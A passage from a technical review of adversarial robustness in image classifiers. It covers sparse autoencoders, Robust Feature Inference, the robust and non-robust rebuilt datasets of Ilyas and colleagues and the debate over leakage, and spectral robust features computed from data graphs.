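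*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows, through experiments on toy models and vision transformers, that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. The experiments don't show that superposition is necessary, and in the example with coordinates A and B, B is fragile without it. We therefore shouldn't expect separating overlapping features to make every feature robust.

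### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's activations h, turns them into a longer list of numbers z, and uses z to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W·h + b)

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D·d_D

The directions d₁ to d_D form the dictionary, and D is usually several times the number of units. Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary to minimise

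‖h − h′‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. If the directions were perpendicular unit vectors, the best value for each entry would be the component of h along that direction minus λ/2, or zero if the result is negative. The penalty therefore removes weak entries but also makes strong ones too small. A TopK autoencoder avoids this shrinkage by keeping only the k largest entries for each input, with no penalty on their size.

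Each zᵢ is a feature, so we can measure its ρ and γ the same way as a unit's. To measure γ, the attack has to perturb the pixels and compute gradients through both the frozen network and the autoencoder's first step.

The dictionary size and the sparsity are harder to choose. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure that helps. They compute each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then the number of effective features,

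F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker entries count for less. By this measure, a layer is in superposition if F is greater than its number of units. On toy models with known features, F computed from an autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

They then varied the dictionary size for a network with 64 hidden units, from half to 16 times the number of units. With λ at 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01, F kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into finer and finer pieces. With λ at 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features entirely. A reasonable procedure is to enlarge the dictionary until F stops growing, and to raise λ if it never does. F still depends on dictionary size and λ, so a comparison between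 two models is only fair if both autoencoders use the same values.

An autoencoder that reconstructs its input accurately may still learn an unreliable dictionary. Bereska and colleagues warn that a different random start can give a different number of features for the same network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also distinguishes between how an autoencoder behaves and whether its features are reproducible. Before interpreting a dictionary entry, it makes sense to train several autoencoders and check that roughly the same direction appears in most of them.

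### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNet-18s

Gorton and Lewis trained TopK autoencoders on activations from four ImageNet ResNet-18s, one standard and three adversarially trained at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. The activations came from the outputs of each network's four main stages. Each autoencoder had a dictionary eight times as wide as the layer, with k set to 8, 16 or 32. They first standardised each model's activations so that differences in scale would not affect the comparison of reconstruction errors. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately at equal k.

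Anyone repeating this should check the dictionary sizes, because the stage widths that Gorton and Lewis list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths from 64 to 512, so a dictionary for its last stage would have 4,096 entries, not 16,384.

Less superposition in robust models could explain the lower error, since the autoencoder would have fewer features to represent and fewer overlaps to separate. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another cause, but robust networks also discard detail, so their activations may vary along fewer directions. Such activations are easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. Comparing each autoencoder with a simple projection onto a fixed number of directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

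They also counted how many dictionary entries were active on 100,000 ordinary and 100,000 attacked pictures. In the last stage, the average count rose from 126 on ordinary pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step FGSM attack. In the earlier stages, PGD raised it by between 12% and 39%. The large rise fits the idea that attackers activate many overlapping features at once. However, an autoencoder may need extra entries to represent any unusual activations, so the count alone doesn't prove that interference caused the wrong predictions.

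These experiments show that the method works on robust vision models, but Gorton and Lewis did not measure the usefulness or robust usefulness of individual dictionary entries, which is the most important step for extraction. It is therefore unclear whether the entries are better robust features than the units they replace.

### Whether robust models store fewer features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 units, to find out which features adversarial training removes. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, then trained standard and robust networks at four levels of sparsity. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

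The set-up makes this close match likely. The adversary's L2 radius was a tenth of the average length of an input, or roughly 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the adversary can create or erase it. A strong feature lies between about 4.7 and 6 when it is active, and the adversary can change it by less than a third. Elimadi made some features robust by giving them larger amplitudes, and adversarial training then recovered the division between strong and weak features, much as the best robust classifier gave coordinate B a weight of zero. The network was also trained to reconstruct inputs, not to predict labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that are weak but useful for classification.

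When all features had equal amplitude, the robust networks also dropped more features than the standard ones at all four sparsity levels. But Elimadi chose these levels because the difference was consistent there. Both kinds of network drop most features when the features are much less sparse, and keep all of them when they are much sparser.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They trained networks with PGD on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured F with the same autoencoder settings throughout. The direction of the change depended on how hard the task was relative to the size of the network:

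| Network and task | Change in F after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to double |
| Ten classes | Down by as much as 60%, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer of 8 units | Down, however many classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | Up, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Down by as much as 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |
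| The same ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, late layers | No increase |

They interpret this to mean that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it withstand attacks, while a network without it has to give some features up. The pattern is not perfectly regular. With three classes, for example, a radius of 0.1 increased F while a radius of 0.3 reduced it, which they have no explanation for.

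The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis and of Elimadi have only one unit for every five features, so one would expect them to lose some features. A ResNet-18 that has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes is probably short of capacity too. The results may therefore be compatible, although reconstruction error and F are different measures and Bereska and colleagues did not test ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues used radii from 0.1 to 0.3, which are normal for MNIST but, if they are L∞ radii, several times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. So the fourfold increase in the late layers may not occur in a typical robust CIFAR-10 model.

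Until someone checks this, it is unwise to assume that a robust network needs a smaller dictionary, especially in the late layers of a wide network. The increases are also evidence against the simplest explanation of why robust models are easier to visualise, which is that they have fewer features to tell apart.

### Robust Feature Inference

Singh and colleagues use linear algebra instead of a second network to look for better directions. Their method, Robust Feature Inference, ranks directions by a score that has a short derivation. Let φ be the activations of the penultimate layer, β the final layer's weights for one class, and Σ = E[φφᵀ] the covariance matrix of the activations, assuming they have zero mean.

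1. Assume that the correct output for the class is y = βᵀφ plus independent noise with variance σ².
2. Choose some perpendicular directions and let P be the projection that keeps only the part of φ along them. The usefulness of what remains is E[y · βᵀPφ] = βᵀΣPβ.
3. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, an L2 attack of size ε can move it by at most Lε. The attack then lowers the usefulness by at most Lε · ‖β‖ · √(σ² + βᵀΣβ), whichever directions P keeps.
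4. To raise the lower bound on robust usefulness, one therefore has to raise βᵀΣPβ. Restrict the choice to the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. An eigenvector u with variance v then contributes v · (βᵀu)².

The method keeps the K directions with the highest scores for each class, pools them across classes, and projects the final layer's weights onto them. The new layer is the same size as the old one, so making predictions takes no longer.

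Coordinates A and B show how this can recover a robust feature. Here they serve as the penultimate activations, and the standard classifier gives them weights of 0.33 and 30. One eigenvector points almost exactly along A, with a variance of 18.0 and a score of 61. The other points almost exactly along B, with a variance of 0.055 and a score of 49. Keeping only the A direction, which has the higher score, gives 84% ordinary accuracy and 80% under attack, about the same as the best robust classifier. The standard classifier got 99.9% and 5% because of its large weight on B.

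The margin is narrow, however. If A's mean were 2 instead of 3, A would still be robust at this radius, but the scores would be 34 and 65, and the method would keep the fragile direction. This can happen because step 3 applies the same penalty to every direction.

The theory doesn't determine K either. A single direction per class already attains the maximum if it doesn't have to be an eigenvector of Σ, and under that restriction adding directions never lowers the bound. Singh and colleagues set K to the number of classes, partly because the variances in their CIFAR-10 networks drop sharply after the tenth direction.

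The gains are consistent but small. On CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s trained with three variants of adversarial training, the method raised accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack by 1.6 to 2.2 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points or less. It also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72% on a wider CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench, and from 31.08% to 31.29% on a CIFAR-100 network. But applying the same projection one layer earlier in a PGD-trained ResNet-18 lowered accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 36.1%.

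For extraction, the method can discard directions that contribute little to any class. This takes little compute and needs only the saved activations and the final layer's weights. The method can correct for rotation but not for superposition, because its directions are perpendicular and so can never outnumber the units.

### Networks trained to split the features

Before sparse autoencoders became common in this field, several groups tried to explicitly split a network's activations into robust and non-robust parts. Wu and colleagues' robustness feature adapter is a recent example. Two older methods show why such a split is hard to evaluate.

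In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) added random noise to each unit in the last convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network. They adjusted each unit's noise to keep the prediction correct, while a second loss term, the information bottleneck, limited how much information got through. They called a unit robust if it could take more noise than the largest natural variance of any unit, and non-robust otherwise. They then set one group or the other to zero and ran the rest of the network.

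With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the robust units alone gave 99.87% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 99.38% under PGD, compared with 79.73% and 44.71% for the whole network. A subset of units should not normally do so much better than the whole network. The likely reason is that Kim and colleagues used the correct label to adjust the noise, so the choice of units can reveal that label. Nobody has the correct label when making a real prediction, so the 99% figures don't estimate how well these features would predict new pictures. The method may still help to analyse pictures with known labels, for instance by finding which units an attack has disturbed.

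Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained three small encoders on top of a shared network. They trained the robust encoder to produce similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version, and a classifier to label both correctly from those outputs. They trained the non-robust encoder to support the correct label on the ordinary picture and a wrong one on the attacked version, and the third encoder to record whether the picture had been attacked. Further loss terms encouraged the three outputs to be as independent as possible while together containing enough information to rebuild the original activations.

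In this line of work, a good result under PGD is weak evidence that the features were separated successfully, because accuracy can be much lower under the stronger AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the robust encoder and a network trained with TRADES had almost the same ordinary accuracy (83.52% and 83.50%). Under PGD, the encoder scored 57.97% and the TRADES network 52.80%, but under AutoAttack the gap shrank to 53.64% against 52.70%. A version of the encoder trained with a different attack loss scored 63.28% under PGD and only 48.30% under AutoAttack. In the same tests, the accuracy of AFD-WGAN, an earlier separation method, fell from 59.38% under PGD to 37.33% under AutoAttack.

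Wang and colleagues also used the third encoder as a detector. It distinguished ordinary from attacked pictures almost perfectly, so they sent the pictures it classified as ordinary to a standard network, which raised accuracy on ordinary pictures to 96.20%. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool it too, and attacked pictures that got past it would reach the standard network, which has 0% accuracy under PGD.

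### Robust and non-robust features that share a pattern

All these methods work best if robust and non-robust features respond to different things in the picture. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested whether they do. A non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset that has nothing to do with the object, or to a small part of a larger, robust pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer et al. call features of the second kind entangled.

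They trained networks to rely on non-robust features, using altered pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues. For one network, they altered each picture towards a random class and labelled it as that class, so robust features were almost useless for predicting the label. For a control network, they chose the new class by a fixed rule, so robust features consistently pointed to the wrong class.

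They then made test pictures in which, ideally, only robust features matched the label. For each original test picture, they inverted the penultimate activations of a robust network, starting the search from an unrelated picture. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the first network should perform at chance on these pictures, and the control should perform below chance. The table gives the range over robust networks trained at L2 radii from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 is a set of nine groups of animals.

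| Trained on | CIFAR-10, original test | CIFAR-10, robust features only | ImageNet-9, original test | ImageNet-9, robust features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random new labels | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed wrong labels (control) | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The first network does clearly better than guessing on both datasets, but a slight correlation between robust features and its random labels could explain some of its accuracy. The control excludes this explanation because robust features can only lower its accuracy. On ImageNet-9, the control is still right about twice as often as guessing would be. On CIFAR-10, it is only one to four points above chance, so the evidence there is much weaker.

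The test pictures may also contain some non-robust signal. Springer and colleagues made them using a robust network, and if its units still contain a small fragile component, as Allen-Zhu and Li's account allows, the search may copy some of that signal into the pictures. This would raise the control's score even without entanglement. The risk is greatest at the smallest radius, 1/16, but on ImageNet-9 the control did about as well at radius 1.

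If the nose texture is both a fragile feature and part of the robust pattern "dog", no choice of units or directions will fully separate the robust signal from the fragile signal. Removing every fragile direction would also remove some of the evidence for the dog. It is more realistic to choose how much fine detail to keep, which the training radius already controls. In another test by Springer and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 58.3% of the pictures correctly when the activations came from another standard network. This rose to 79.9% when they came from a network trained at radius 1/16, and fell to 56.3% at radius 1. A small training radius thus seems to favour features that other networks also use, while a larger one removes some of them.

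## Building a training set that contains mainly robust features

Researchers can also separate robust features in the data instead of inside a network. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt every training picture so that, ideally, only the features used by a robust network still predict the label. They then trained a network on the new pictures, with no attack during training, and tested whether it was robust.

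### How to rebuild the pictures

The method applies inversion to the whole training set:

1. Adversarially train a network on the original data. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
2. Take a training picture x with label y and save its penultimate activations g(x).
3. Draw another training picture x′ at random, whatever its label.
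4. Change x′ by gradient descent to reduce ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖. Give every step the same L2 length, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step.
5. Store the result with the label y.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every training picture, then train an ordinary network on the stored pairs.

On CIFAR-10, step 4 makes 1,000 updates of length 0.1, so the search can travel a total distance of up to 100. Two CIFAR-10 images can't be more than about 55 apart, so the search can go as far as it needs to.

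In the resulting robust set, every feature of the robust network should be as useful as before, and every other feature should have a usefulness of zero. Step 4 approximately achieves the first aim. The second depends on the assumption that the search leaves all other features as they were in x′. Those features would then carry no information about y, because x′ was chosen independently of y.

The two-coordinate example shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the robust network's only feature is A, the target has A = 3 and B = 0.3, and the starting point has A = −3.5 and B = −0.25. The search moves A to 3 and leaves B at −0.25, so across the whole set B no longer predicts the label. Now suppose the network's feature is A + 0.05·B, which is still robust. The search then moves B by 0.05 for every unit it moves A, which gives B a usefulness of about 0.48 in the new set, half its original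 value, instead of zero. The best linear classifier for this set would still be robust, because A + 0.05·B contains all the set's information about the label, but a deep network has many more ways to use the label information in B.

### What an ordinary network learns from the robust set

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a non-robust set in the same way, but with a standard network in step 1. They also tried starting the search from random noise instead of a picture. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, with L2 attacks:

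| Training | Unaltered | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust set (from pictures) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust set (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, non-robust set (from pictures) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust set (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

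The control shows that rebuilding pictures does not by itself make a network robust. It also shows that a network needs little of what people see in a picture. Most pictures in the non-robust set look mislabelled because they tend to resemble the starting picture x′, yet a network trained on them gets 87.68% of ordinary pictures right. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, so the pictures don't simply encode the old network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, with 2,000 search steps of length 1, and reported the accuracies in a chart.

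A network trained on the robust set lacks much of the source network's robustness. At radius 0.25, the network trained on the noise-started set withstood attacks on 77.33% of its own training images, 62.49% of rebuilt test images and 48.27% of original test images. So some of the loss comes from overfitting and some from the difference between rebuilt and original images.

### Training on non-robust features alone

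The companion experiment asks whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a standard network and labelled each altered picture with the attack's target class, as in their test for contaminated features. The attack took 100 PGD steps within an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. In the random-target set, the target is a random class. In the fixed-target set, it is always the next class in a fixed order. They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels:

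| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target set is the harder test because its robust features consistently point to the wrong class. To see what the CIFAR-10 network had learned, Ilyas and colleagues scored it against test labels shifted by the same rule. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of the images. When they used a robust network to make the set, the predictions of the network trained on it matched the shifted labels on 65.5%, so that network had mostly learned from the robust features.

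The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%. Years of tuning on the usual test set are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

### Robust features that leak into the random-target set

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that a network might learn from faint robust signals in the perturbations. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues gave an example of how this could happen. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label before the attack. The attack moves it by 0.1 towards the label every time, so the average of label times feature rises from 0 to 0.1, and a network can learn from that. With fixed targets, the average starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so the feature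 still points to the class opposite the label.

To measure the leak, Goh used the ten outputs of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10 as features. Because these features are linear, their robustness at an L2 radius of 0.25 can be computed exactly. Goh then trained a linear classifier on these features alone and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% when trained on the random-target set and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target set, compared with 10% for guessing.

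Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result, not the CIFAR-10 total of 63.3%. With the CIFAR-10 total, the leak accounts for 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above guessing, or about a quarter. This is a lower bound, since ten linear features can't capture every robust signal. When Ilyas and colleagues made the random-target set with a robust network, training on it gave 25.2% accuracy, which probably reflects the same kind of leak.

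Ilyas and colleagues accepted the objection and said it was one of their reasons for building the fixed-target set. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result is more convincing. The fixed-target figure of 43.7% is therefore better to cite as evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations may not matter. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the incorrect labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network trained only on those labelled pictures classified 91.04% of real digits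 correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the model that produced them, so training on them is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new network must be copying features rather than weights, because the experiment also works across architectures. It would not do well on ordinary pictures if those features were useless there. For example, a half-trained network might label green pictures "frog", and a new network could learn a crude but real connection between green and frogs.

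This seems a good answer, but Wallace's description also applies to the robust set, which Ilyas and colleagues themselves call a form of distillation. The set contains the features that one robust network learned. Using a different network, norm or radius would give a different set, and none would contain every robust feature in CIFAR-10.

### Attacks that carry no learnable features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that teach a new network nothing useful. The attack has to make one ResNet-18 predict the target class while ten others, trained from different random starts, continue to predict the correct class. This discourages any change that would look like the target class to networks in general. Nakkiran then made fixed-target sets with this attack and with ordinary PGD:

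| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time but rarely fooled a new one. A network trained on the perturbed images learned the wrong, shifted labels from the robust features, as expected if the perturbations contained nothing useful.

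Nakkiran also made a dataset in which a network is fragile even though the data have no fragile signal. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network was still robust after one epoch of training.

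Engstrom and colleagues had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They replied that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks, which fits their own finding from training five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's set is also evidence against Wallace's argument, because its labels match the attacked model's predictions as well as the PGD set's labels do, yet a network trained on it does not recover the model.

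They also said that networks trained on the fixed-target set generalise better from its non-robust features than from its robust ones. This holds for their own set and for Nakkiran's L2 set, but not for the L∞ set made with PGD, where accuracy was 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the unshifted ones. How much a network relies on non-robust rather than robust features therefore depends on the attack and the training details.

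### Telling the two kinds of attack apart

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With Nakkiran's attack, these fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. They then developed a score for how far any single attack relies on features of the data:

1. Train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, from different random starts.
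2. Average their predicted probabilities for the original picture, and do the same for the attacked one.
3. Measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical.
4. Divide by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes involved.

A score near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' responses to the picture about as much as replacing it with a real picture of the other class would. A score near 0 indicates a bug in one particular network.

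For a standard CIFAR-10 network under L∞ attacks of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. A fixed-target set made with a very small radius would therefore contain many bugs, and a new network would learn little from it.

High accuracy at a small radius is also weak evidence of robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights instead of the pictures during training. It removed bugs, raising accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowering the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it didn't make the features more robust. The average L2 change needed to manipulate them stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network.

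### Whether the features are useful to other kinds of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), asked whether the two sets remain useful when a network learns without labels. They tried three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to different versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its activations. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures as a share of what the same method achieves when trained on the original pictures:

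| Learning method | CIFAR-10, robust set | CIFAR-10, non-robust set | Tiny-ImageNet, robust set | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The robust set keeps most of its usefulness under every learning method, while the non-robust set is useful mainly for supervised learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network were also useful mainly for the method they came from. A new contrastive network trained on them scored 60.02%, but a supervised one scored only 18.71%.

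This is consistent with the fixed-target result, because ρ defines usefulness as predicting labels, which non-robust features do. A method that doesn't use labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern in a picture that otherwise looks like noise or like something else. Still, the table strongly supports using the robust set to get features that can be reused across many tasks.

### Whether the robust set makes a network robust

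Li and colleagues' other finding is less encouraging. They trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way on robust versions of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with both PGD and AutoAttack:

| Source of the robust set | L2 0.5, PGD | L2 0.5, AutoAttack | L∞ 4/255, PGD | L∞ 4/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-robust network | 15.71% | 3.65% | 6.36% | 0.54% |
| L∞-robust network | 13.96% | 5.03% | 17.63% | 3.52% |

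Models trained with methods that learn without labels had between 0.23% and 2.73% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, no better overall than when the same methods were used on ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues had tried to rule out such a result. They attacked their network with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. But both attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking could have weakened both. Li and colleagues suspect masking because gradient steps also produced the training pictures. Overestimates of this kind are common. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

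Some of the 48% robust accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured at radius 0.25 may be real, since Li and colleagues used larger perturbations. The 22% to 29% measured at radius 0.5 now looks much too high. This also weakens Engstrom and colleagues' argument that the robust set proves that changing only the data can produce robust models.

Li and colleagues' further claim that there is no evidence of extractable robust features in real datasets is too strong. The strongest networks in RobustBench label most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack, so they must use some signals that survive it. Only the attempt to pass those signals on through pictures and ordinary training failed.

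Crawford and colleagues investigated why a network trained on their robust set had only 2.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, when the adversarially trained network used to make the set had 61.6%. If the robust set merely failed to protect against bugs, most successful attacks on the new network should have had low scores. Only 9.6% of them scored below 0.1, so the attacks were manipulating features of the data. When the researchers used the new network to build another robust set, its images resembled the starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network. The new network had evidently learned non-robust features from images that should not have contained any.

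They attribute this to the entanglement that Springer and colleagues had tested for. When the search adds a dog to a picture, it also adds some of the dog's fine texture, and ordinary training can rely on the texture and ignore the dog. On this account, the assumption behind step 4 fails for exactly the features it was supposed to neutralise, and more search steps would not fix it.

### Comparing what different networks encode

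This procedure can also show how far networks rely on the same signals. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) used it to study normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations to stabilise training. Batch normalisation, the most common kind, raised a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.15% to 95.6%, but lowered its accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.25 from 29.24% to 9.15%.

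Benz and colleagues trained five versions of a VGG16 network, four with different normalisation layers and one with none. They rebuilt the pictures from each version's activations and tested the other four versions on them. Averaged over those four, the accuracies were:

| Normalisation in the source network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 80% |
| Batch | 52% | 83% |
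| Layer | 56% | 73% |
| Group | 56% | 64% |
| Instance | 37% | 60% |

After standard training, the other networks recognised features from the network without normalisation more easily than features from the normalised versions. Benz and colleagues think this suggests that normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features, which other networks are less likely to share. Adversarial training made every version's features easier for other networks to recognise, and features from the network with batch normalisation were then recognised slightly better than features from the one without. The test doesn't show what the shared features are, and some of the differences may come from how well the search works on each network.

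They also built a set in which the two kinds of feature conflict. They took pictures from the robust set for one class, added non-robust features of another, and tracked a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation as it trained on them. In the first few epochs, its agreement with the robust features rose to about 80%. It then fell sharply, while agreement with the non-robust features slowly rose and overtook it. Without batch normalisation, the network did not use the non-robust features at any point in training.

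This order of learning suggests trying two changes when training on a robust set: stopping early and leaving out batch normalisation. Either might keep the network from learning the fine texture. Benz and colleagues measured attacked accuracy on the robust set with and without batch normalisation, but they used only a ten-step PGD attack. Given Li and colleagues' results, that attack is too weak to establish whether leaving out batch normalisation helps.

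### When a rebuilt dataset is worth the cost

Running 1,000 search steps for each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 takes 50 million forward and backward passes. That is as much computation as 1,000 epochs of standard training, or 125 epochs of the seven-step adversarial training that produced the source network. Ilyas and colleagues used 10,000 steps per picture when they started from noise.

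Someone who only needs a robust classifier can stop after step 1, because the source network is already far more robust than anything trained on the pictures made from it. Someone who needs the features as inputs to a simple predictor can save the network's activations in a single pass. Rebuilding the data makes sense when the pictures themselves are needed to test whether a property of a trained network comes from the data or from the training, to compare networks that have no units in common, or to give a label-free learning method pictures with fewer fragile shortcuts. Ilyas and colleagues have put their four CIFAR-10 sets online for free.

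Any such set needs a test for leakage, and the right test depends on which features are supposed to be missing.

- **Robust features in a non-robust set.** Use fixed targets, and score the new network against both the correct and the shifted labels. Then repeat Goh's test with the penultimate activations of a robust network in place of the ten linear features, which should catch more of the leak. A linear classifier that beats guessing on the correct labels has found one.
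- **Non-robust features in a robust set.** Show the rebuilt pictures to a network trained on a fixed-target set. It should do no better than guessing, but Springer and colleagues found that on nine groups of ImageNet animals such a network was right about twice as often. After training on the robust set, invert the new network's activations, as Crawford and colleagues did, and check whether the pictures still look like the targets.
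- **Features of the starting picture.** Draw the start independently of the label. Benz and colleagues always drew it from a different class, which means that whatever remains of the start rules out one of the possible labels, a small clue that a network can learn.

In Li and colleagues' tests, PGD overstated the robustness of networks trained on a robust set by a factor of about three to twelve. Such networks therefore also need testing with AutoAttack at several radii, including small ones.

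## Computing robust features from distances between data points

Rebuilding a training set requires a robust network, and training that network requires labels. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) computes robust features without a robust network or labels, using only a set of data points and a measure of the distance between any two of them. This makes the method a useful comparison for features taken from robust models.

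They define a robust feature as one that varies across the dataset, which rules out constants, and whose values change little when an adversary moves every point by up to ε. The definition does not use labels either, so a robust feature need not be predictive.

### The graph and its second eigenvector

We can build a graph by treating each data point as a node and joining two nodes with an edge if the points are no more than a threshold distance T apart. A feature assigns a number vᵢ to each node i. The sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all edges measures how much the feature differs between neighbouring points. This sum should be small for a robust feature, because nearby points should have similar values.

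The sum over edges equals vᵀLv, where L is the graph's Laplacian matrix. The diagonal of L holds each node's number of neighbours, and its other entries are −1 for joined pairs and 0 for the rest.

An eigenvector of L is a list of values that L multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue λ. If the squares of the values add up to 1, λ equals the sum over edges. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector can be the constant list, which is useless as a feature. The second eigenvector has the smallest sum over edges of any list whose values average zero and whose squares add up to 1. It therefore varies across the data while differing as little as possible between neighbours.

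The algorithm is short:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of points.
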